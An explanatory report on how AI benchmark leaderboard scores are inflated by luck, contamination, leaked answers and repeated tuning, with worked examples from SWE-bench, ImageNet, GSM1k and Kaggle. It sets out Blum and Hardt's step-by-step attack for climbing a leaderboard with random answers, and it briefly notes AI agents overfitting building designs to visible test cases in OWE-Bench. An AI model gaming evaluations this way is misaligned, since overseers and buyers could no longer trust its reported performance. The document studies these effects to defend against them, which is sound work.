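The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation in the current leaders' scores. They may still reflect real advances, because the previous record was also a winning score and so was probably inflated too, and part of the inflation cancels when the two are compared. But a new record by half a point gives a buyer very little reason to prefer that vendor's system.

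### Other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The estimated inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one system in the top tier. The table shows half of the benchmarks, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Adjusted | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
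| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

Inflation is largest on the two tests with 50 tasks, but it also depends on the size of the leader's margin and how the test is scored. The telecom test is fairly short, but its leader was far enough ahead to win 94% of the draws, so luck had little to do with its first place. WildBench awards partial marks, which vary less from task to task than pass-or-fail results do.

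To check the correction against real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They used one half to choose a winner and estimate its inflation, and the other half to score that winner again. Because the second half played no part in the choice, the winner's score on it is right on average. The winner's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73. Half-length tests have about 1.4 times as much inflation as full ones, so a buyer reading the full leaderboards would face less than 2.38 points of inflation.

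The correction worked well on SWE-bench Verified, where it cut the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. It was less reliable on the shortest tests, where buyers need it most. The winner's corrected score was still 3.2 points too high on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks and about 1.6 points too low on the airline tasks.

The method also can't be used to determine whether a particular winner was lucky. In the simulations it removed 85% of the average inflation, but the typical (root-mean-square) error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. A buyer who subtracts 0.9 points from the top score on SWE-bench Verified gets a less biased estimate, but it could still easily be wrong by a point or two.

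### Is the listed winner really the best?

*SOTA or Luck?* is mainly about how far the top score is inflated. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, measures how often the top-ranked system is truly the best. Its results come from redrawing the test questions many times, using data modeled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The listed winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task.

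The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners instead of a single winner. The set contains every model that the data cannot rule out as the best, and it is built to include the true best model at least 95% of the time. On the six tasks modeled on the leaderboard, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

These figures can make the problem look worse than it is, because a winner counts as wrong even if another model is better by a hundredth of a point, which no customer would notice. The number of models that could plausibly be the best is more useful to a buyer than the 0 to 58% range. If there are 20, a buyer has little reason to pay much more for the one in first place.

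### Longer tests and private tests

Among closely matched systems, inflation is proportional to the standard error, which falls with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving the inflation therefore takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues express this as a rule for test size. To keep expected inflation below ε points, a test needs about

N = (δ/ε)²

tasks, where δ measures how much luck the leading systems have relative to one another. For SWE-bench Verified they estimate δ at about 25, which is the 1.12 points for first place multiplied by √500. Keeping inflation to 1 point would take 631 tasks, half a point would take 2,522, and a quarter of a point 10,086. The rule assumes that the leading systems are exactly tied. If there are real gaps between them, a longer test will eventually reveal the gaps, and inflation will then fall faster than the rule predicts.

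More tasks make the average score more precise, but they don't make one system better at everything. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared leading models on ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one further check: it did not win on most tasks by a clear margin, its lead was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, or removing a few tasks reversed the order. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, such failures were about as common with all 57 as with only seven. These checks measure how uneven a lead is, and adding tasks does not average out unevenness as it does luck. A buyer who needs a system for contract law may therefore do better with the third-place model, even if the test has many tasks.

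Keeping the tasks private reduces overstatement by making it harder for vendors to train on them or tune their systems to them. The winning score is still inflated, because a private test is also a limited sample of tasks, and some systems will suit that sample better than others. Xu and colleagues point out that this inflation remains even when nobody has seen the tasks and each system takes the test only once. A private test may involve more luck than a public one, because few buyers can afford to write hundreds of tasks. A buyer who tested seven closely matched systems on 50 tasks of its own could expect inflation similar to the 3 points on the airline benchmark.

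### What the correction leaves in the score

The method can subtract too much when the leader is well ahead. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points.

The correction deals only with luck, which is a more serious limit for buyers. Xu and colleagues warn that contamination, adaptive submissions (entries that developers adjust in response to earlier scores) and selective reporting can all add further bias. Redrawing the tasks can't reveal any of these. If leaked answers let a system solve an extra tenth of the tasks, about a tenth of the tasks in every draw will carry the same advantage, and the method will treat it as ability. The adjusted 78.3% therefore estimates q + b, true performance plus whatever overstatement the leaders' scores contain.

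## What happened to scores when tests were rebuilt with new questions?

Writing new questions for a test can help separate true performance from overstatement, which redrawing questions from the existing test cannot do. If a system scores well because it has seen the old questions, or because its developer tuned it to them, most of that advantage should disappear on new ones. Researchers have rebuilt several benchmarks for this purpose and run the same systems on the old and new versions.

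A lower score on the new version can mean that the original score was overstated, but it can also mean that the new questions are harder. Nobody can tell which from one system's scores. A buyer comparing several systems may not need to know, because either effect leaves the ranking unchanged if it is the same for every system. The choice depends on how much more one system's score drops than another's.

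### New pictures for old tests

The best-known rebuilt tests are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which measure image recognition. In CIFAR-10, a model sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, and in ImageNet it sorts photographs into a thousand. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often adjusting their models to the same test images. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new pictures for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. They extended the work to ImageNet a year later in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

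The researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from the same collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labeled them, a job paid students had done the first time. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had, for photographs from about the same years. They then showed online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it was its selection frequency. The researchers chose ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies in the new test had the same distribution as those in the original.

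Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. Luck could not explain this, since a test of 10,000 pictures has a margin of error of about one point. Yet the old scores predicted the new ones almost perfectly. On ImageNet the relation was close to a straight line:

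new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, meaning that each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning had inflated the scores of the latest models most, their gains would have shrunk on the new images and the slope would have been below one.

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model that produces this pattern. Each picture has a difficulty τ, and a classifier with skill s gets it right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy is

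Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new pictures are harder on average but just as varied, the quantity inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table shows what accuracy would be if that quantity fell by 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.34 on ImageNet.

| Test | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted by a uniformly harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
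| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.0 |

The predictions are within about a point of the measured scores, so an equal increase in difficulty for every model accounts for most of the drop. It also explains why the best CIFAR-10 models' scores fell least. A model that is right 98% of the time gets most pictures right by a wide margin, so making them slightly harder changes few of its answers.

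The models ranked similarly on the old and new ImageNet tests. PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet-A Large rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new pictures. Because almost all of the drop was shared across models, someone who had picked the old leader would have got a score 10.7 points lower than expected, but less than 0.1 points below the best model's.

### The rebuilt test had a selection effect of its own

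Recht and colleagues also built two easier versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. When they used pictures that at least 70% of labelers had matched to the class, accuracy averaged 3.2 points lower than on the original test. When they used the pictures selected most often in each class, it averaged 2.1 points higher. All the pictures had correct labels, so the 11.8-point average drop on the matched version depended heavily on which of them the researchers chose.

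The matched pictures shouldn't have been harder, because workers had selected them 73% of the time on average, slightly more often than the originals at 71%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of filtering, while the new candidates were an unfiltered mix from Flickr. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same result to be a mediocre picture that got more votes than its clarity warranted.

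Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile holds trick coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, because their records match those of the trick coins. This is another case of the winner's curse. The original records can't show the difference between the two kinds of coin, but another ten flips would.

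A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters α + 1 and β for ImageNet and α and β for the Flickr candidates. If n workers judge each picture, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the matched test resembles ImageNet, and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new test would resemble the unfiltered candidates.

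When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the replacements. The original data were consistent with this, since repeating the matching with five workers' votes instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14. Reweighting the new test by the more precise frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the noise that remained with 40 workers reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

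The corrected slope was 1.01, so a one-point lead on the old test corresponded to a lead of about one point on the new one. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect overfitting to the old test, other differences between the pictures, or noise that the correction missed, such as differences in how strict workers were. The overstatement shared by models on ImageNet was therefore probably a few points at most, about a third of what the first comparison seemed to show.

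### School mathematics

The result for language models was less reassuring. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a private test modeled on GSM8K. The data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the new problems. The writers were not allowed to use language models. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the researchers kept the 1,205 that best matched GSM8K in the size of their answers.

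They also checked that the new problems were no harder. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K came out scored about the same on both tests. These checks matter because imperfect matching between the two tests can produce the same score gap as memorization, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

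The drops varied widely:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
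| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

Scores for the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every model size, while scores for the leading models of the time hardly dropped. GPT-4o scored highest on both GSM8K and the rebuilt test, so a buyer who chose the model with the top GSM8K score would have chosen correctly.

A buyer comparing cheaper models on the old problems could have chosen the wrong one. Math-Shepherd, a small model specialized in mathematics, led Claude 3 Haiku by 4.1 points on the old problems but trailed it by 2.2 on the new ones. The same reversal occurred when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different prompt. But with the second prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop between the old and new problems shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 and Phi-3 Medium's disappeared, so a single model's drop is weak evidence about its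 developer.

Across all 63 models, the drop averages 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Some of that spread is luck, since one model's drop has a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 80%. Without that luck, the drops would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, half the figure assumed for vendor-specific overstatement in the ten-vendor example. Overstatement in vendors' own scores could vary more, because Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which removed any gain from favorable settings.

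Memorization explains part of the difference between models. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.36 in the body of their paper, but their abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would imply a correlation of 0.6. There were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd's score dropped a lot even though it assigned the old problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models' scores barely dropped even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

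Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept test questions out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the leading models of 2024 may have shown no drop partly because school arithmetic had become easy for them, and scores for the same developers' models could still drop when harder tests are rebuilt.

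### Reworked questions

Later studies did find drops on harder mathematics. *VeRA* (2026) turned existing problems into templates that require the same computation on new inputs, instead of commissioning new problems. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, the average score of 16 models fell by 14.2 points, and every model did worse. The drop was about twice as large as on an AIME set that had circulated for less time, and sets that were easier or less widely circulated did not show it. This suggests that familiarity with the published problems was the main cause, since new inputs alone should have lowered scores about as much on the more recent AIME set. Because all 16 models did worse, at least part of the overstatement is shared across models.

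*GSM-SEM* (2026) also found larger drops on older tests. It changed the content of questions while preserving the answers, and 14 models consistently scored lower on the altered versions. Outside school mathematics, accuracy fell by 5% on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test from 2022, barely changed on a logic test from 2024, and did not fall on one from November 2025. A buyer can expect less inflation of this kind from a recent test than from a famous old one.

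### Newer and harder questions

Some tests allow a comparison by date because new questions keep appearing. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses human-written puzzles and compares accuracy on those posted in 2020 or earlier with accuracy on those posted after April 2026:

| Model | Older puzzles | Newest puzzles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7 | 66.7 | 10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 60.7 | 6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 63.6 | 56.0 | 8 |
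| Kimi K3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3 | 53.6 | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5 | 32.0 | 24 |
| Sonnet 5 | 54.9 | 36.5 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 16 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.6 | 19.6 | 10 |

The five best models stayed on top in nearly the same order. Lower down, the drops differed enough to change which model a buyer would choose. Grok 4.7 led Sonnet 5 by 1.6 points on the older puzzles but trailed it by 4.5 on the newest. Contamination may not explain this reversal, because Grok's training data extended to June 2026 and may have included the newest puzzles too. The training data for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 may also have included them. Nobody matched the old and new puzzles for difficulty, so the newest may be harder in ways that hurt some models more than others.

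Cognition explicitly designed *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) to be harder than its predecessor, the coding test FrontierCode 1.1. The new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, and its graders apply stricter standards.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
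| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 22.7 |

The first two kept their places, while SWE-2 fell from third to last of the six. These differences are large, but they are not evidence that anyone overstated a score. SWE-2 may have been good at the smaller tasks in the first version but worse at the larger ones in the second. A buyer whose own work resembles the larger tasks should use the newer scores, whether or not anyone overstated the older ones.

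Measuring overstatement requires a reference that could not have overfitted. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, includes a task in which AI agents design a concrete building. The agents developed their designs on one set of cases and were then tested on a hidden set. Their scores fell by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs, and about half of that excess was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The raw drop would have made the overfitting look worse than it was. For GSM1k, human solvers and the two early language models served as the reference.

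### Corrected grading and leaked answers

Rebuilding a test can also raise scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very hard academic questions, some of which had errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the errors raised seven models' scores by between 7.6 and 10.8 points. The gains were similar across models, but they differed enough that a lead of two or three points could have reversed. After *JAMMEval* (2026) cleaned up a set of Japanese tests for models that read images, every score rose and the rankings hardly changed. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) rescored a leaderboard of agents, the leader rose from 82.2% to as much as 90.8% and stayed first, but several others moved three or more places.

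Stricter grading had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept the 500 tasks but strengthened the checks on half of them, and the stricter checks rejected about a fifth of the solutions examined. The top five systems lost an average of 14.6 points. The leader fell to fifth, the second-placed system became first, and all of the top 30 changed rank. The top systems were too close for the original test to separate, so even a small change would have reordered many of them. Much of the loss was shared across systems, but their losses differed enough to change the winner.

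A different kind of correction removes credit for questions that a model has demonstrably memorized. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question and checked the additional text for other test questions with their answers. They marked every test question found this way as wrong.

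| Base model | Original average | Without credit for leaked questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first to last after the adjustment, which is as clear a case of vendor-specific overstatement as any in this literature. But the adjustment is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any leaked question without having seen it. If each model could have solved about two-thirds of the leaked questions it got right, which is plausible for models that average around 80%, ERNIE would still tie with Hy3-preview for first place. On the other hand, the method misses any leaked question that a model does not recite word for word. The leak certainly happened, but these two problems make it unclear how large an advantage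 it gave.

### How long a new test stays new

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* called that coding benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By May there was another alternative, DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 tasks that its developers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. According to VentureBeat, the leading models' scores spanned about 30 points on SWE-bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. Because DeepSWE is a harder test, the drop reflects both lower ability on long tasks and any overstatement on the older benchmark.

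By November, researchers were already testing whether DeepSWE scores had become inflated too. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's drop was 2.5 points larger, a difference too small to distinguish from luck on 89 tasks, and its lead only shrank from 8 points to 5.5. A buyer choosing the higher scorer would have picked Kimi on either version, but the original score would have led them to expect about 16 points more than Kimi achieved on the altered tasks.

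The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, but a drop of that size within six months suggests that a test's publication date offers little protection by itself. A buyer comparing finalists learns more from checking whether the tasks are newer than each system's training data. If only one finalist could have seen the tasks in training, the comparison favors that system.

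## Does repeated tuning against one test inflate the leaders?

A vendor can overstate its score without training on leaked answers if it runs the same test many times and keeps whatever changes raise the score. Some of those changes improve the system, but others only suit the particular questions in the test, and their gains vanish on new tasks, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Sampling luck averages zero when nobody selects for it, but a vendor that keeps only the changes that raised its score keeps the good luck and discards the bad, so its score is too high on average.

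### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how bad this could get. Suppose a competition keeps the answers to n yes-or-no questions secret and tells entrants only what share they got right. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can then climb the leaderboard in four steps:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Record the score of each set.
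3. Throw away every set that scored below 50%.
4. Answer each question by a majority vote of the remaining sets, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, the score of a random set has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The half that survive step 3 average about 0.6 points above 50%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question. A majority vote combines these advantages and gets roughly Φ(√(k/(πn))) of the questions right, where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table gives the approximate scores in percent, all of which would be 50% on new questions.

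| Random sets submitted | Best single set, 4,000 questions | Majority vote, 4,000 questions | Best single set, 500 questions | Majority vote, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 61 | 57 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 81 | 59 | 99 |

When someone fixes all k submissions in advance, the largest error among their scores grows in proportion to √(log k/n). When submissions can depend on earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10. The attack achieves the faster growth even though only its last submission depends on earlier scores.

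A well-meaning analyst can inflate a test score by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who has 10,000 variables and wants to predict a yes-or-no label. The analyst looks for variables that correlate with the label in the training data, then checks each one on a holdout, a separate set of data reserved for testing. The analyst drops the variables that fail the check and combines 500 of the rest into a model. The model scored over 63% on the holdout, although the labels were random and therefore unpredictable. Using the holdout to choose variables had fitted the model to chance patterns in that data. A vendor follows a similar procedure when it tries each prompt change on a benchmark and keeps the ones that raise the score.

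### Revealing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what entrants can learn from their scores. It reveals a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. An entrant can clear a margin of η only about 1/η times before reaching a perfect score, so an entrant learns little about the test even from thousands of submissions. With k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely rises with k.

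A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. In simulations, it held up against an attack designed for it. Blum and Hardt also reran a photo-rating contest from Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, using 1,785 real submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, and the only changes in the top ten were between fifth and eighth place. Honest entrants would therefore have lost little, though the contest had little overfitting to correct.

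The Ladder is weaker against an entrant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A vendor that enters several private variants of one model, as some have on Arena, resembles an entrant with several accounts.

Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for analysts who want to ask many different questions of the same data. The analyst can use the training data freely, but can reach the holdout only through a program. For each question, the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. After a fixed number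 of these noisy answers, the program stops answering questions. The threshold is also slightly random, which makes it harder to probe.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good model. But the reported accuracy was less precise. With the threshold at 4 points, it could be off by as much as 4 points, which is more than the gap between many leading AI systems.

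Both remedies need someone other than the vendor to hold the answers. On a public benchmark, a vendor can run the test itself and see which questions its system got wrong.

### What happened in 120 competitions

The theory describes the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to find out what usually happens.

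Kaggle's rules provide a natural experiment. Entrants receive all the test questions without the answers and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle secretly divides the questions into a public part and a private part. The leaderboard shows only public scores during the contest, and private scores decide the winner. If entrants overfit to the leaderboard, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. The division is normally random, so the two parts should be equally difficult, which removes the main problem with rebuilt tests.

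Competitors' public scores predicted their private scores well. In the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the average gap between the two was mostly within 2 points and about as likely to be negative as positive. One of these competitions had more than 35,000 submissions and showed no large effect. The other 86 competitions used different measures and had similar results, although the data did not allow error bars for them.

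Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and all five had design flaws. In one, about robots, the two parts of the test came from different distributions. Another, on decoding brain recordings, used data from only seven people. The other three had very small tests, with 90 to 400 questions in the public part.

The strongest entries showed slightly more overfitting. In a contest about insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions had public scores about 1 point higher than their private scores. But in a speech recognition contest, the top tenth did about 1 point better on the private part. Statistical tests showed more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but on large tests even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues estimated the typical effect at less than 1 point.

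This should reassure buyers who worry that a system will fall short of its score, but it is less reassuring about the risk of choosing the wrong system. Roelofs and colleagues did not analyze changes in rank, because closely matched entries can swap places through luck alone. They suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which makes it closer in size to the flawed contests than to the reassuring ones.

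### Why so little overfitting?

One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that entrants in effect apply the Ladder themselves if they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer another explanation, that competing models make many of the same mistakes. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test that had shown little sign of overfitting when it was rebuilt. On average, any two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. A test that happens to suit one model therefore tends to suit the others too, so trying many similar models gives fewer separate chances of a lucky high score than trying many dissimilar ones.

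A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a vendor tries k equally good variants of its system and reports the best score. If the luck of any two variants has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is

m_k σ_e √(1 − ρ)

where m_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a bell curve, as before, and σ_e is the standard error of one score. For 20 variants that each solve 80% of 500 tasks, the inflation is 3.3 points if their luck is independent. Agreement of 85% at ImageNet's typical accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the inflation to 2.1 points.

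Mania and colleagues express the benefit of similarity between models as the number of models that a test can safely score. Standard theory guarantees that ImageNet's test, which has 50,000 pictures, can score about 257,000 models chosen in advance with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. A test of 500 tasks can't offer the same guarantee even for one model, because a system that truly solves 80% of tasks will score more than a point above or below 80% over half the time.

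Mania and colleagues studied only image classifiers and left open whether models for other tasks are as similar. Variants of one language model may well be more alike than 66 separately designed classifiers, but a vendor could produce systems that fail on quite different tasks by changing the scaffold, the software around the model.

### Choosing the best prompt

These studies predate the current way of building AI products, in which developers often leave the model alone and search for the prompt, examples or settings that get the most out of it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a different team from the one behind GSM1k, studied how this search affects the reported score. They propose a method called SIREN, which works as follows:

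1. Finish the search, then freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts or settings. Nobody may add to it afterward.
2. Take a set of questions that played no part in the search and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher-scoring candidates more weight.
4. Score the candidates on the second half, and average those scores using the weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and report the overall average with a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the weights as well as in the scores.

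Each split uses one half of the questions to choose a candidate and the other half to grade it, so luck on the first half doesn't raise the candidate's score on the second.

A simulation shows what happens without this separation. In it, two systems are equally good, and so are all their candidate prompts. Each developer tests its prompts on the same 500 questions and reports the best score. System B always has three prompts, while the number for system A varies.

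| Candidates for system A | Inflation in A's score (points) | How often A beats B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

With 50 candidates, A appears to lead by 2.5 points and nearly always wins, only because its developer tried more prompts. This overstatement is specific to the vendor and requires no dishonesty. It also adds a second round of selection. Xu and colleagues measured the luck from picking the top system on a leaderboard, but each system there may already be the luckiest of many versions its developer tried.

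Tests on real models gave a milder result. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The best candidate scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference figure, depending on the subject and the search method. Most of that gap probably reflects a better prompt rather than inflation, because the reference is a weighted average of the whole shortlist, including the weaker prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. With two candidates scoring 80% and 70%, for example, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%.

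A fairer comparison uses fresh data to check each method against what it is trying to estimate. The best candidate's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24. Both were right about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. The simulation exaggerates the problem because all its candidates are equally good, so only luck separates them. In a real shortlist, some prompts are better than others, and the same model probably answers many questions the same way whichever prompt it gets.

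But the experiment also leaves out the most worrying part of the process, in which a developer reads its system's failures on the test, writes a new prompt to fix them and tests again. The experiment's candidates came from a separate set of training questions, and it used the test questions only to pick the best candidate. Repeatedly revising a prompt in response to test failures is much closer to the situation in which error can grow with √k.

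### From Kaggle to commercial vendors

The reassuring results apply most directly to tests that resemble a Kaggle contest, with thousands of questions, secret answers, limits on how often entrants can submit, and a final score based on questions they had received no feedback on. A large private benchmark run by a third party can meet these conditions. If it does, a buyer has little reason to worry about adaptive overfitting, even after many vendors have used it.

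Many reported scores come from tests that meet none of these conditions. The answers are public, the vendor can run the test as often as it likes, and the test may have only a few hundred tasks. The incentives differ too. Kaggle entrants learned their scores on the private part only after the contest ended, and anyone who overfit to the public part risked losing the prize. A vendor's reported score is equivalent to the public score, and usually no private score follows.

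There is little direct evidence about tuning by vendors. Some language models scored several points lower on the rebuilt mathematics and coding tests, but either leaked answers or tuning could explain those drops. The clearest recent sign of overfitting to visible cases comes from the building designs in OWE-Bench, where AI agents rather than vendors did the tuning.

If every finalist tuned equally, the ranking would stay largely the same. The greater risk is comparing a vendor that tried fifty configurations with one that ran the test once. On a test of 500 tasks, a lead of two or three points for the first vendor could come entirely from its extra attempts.

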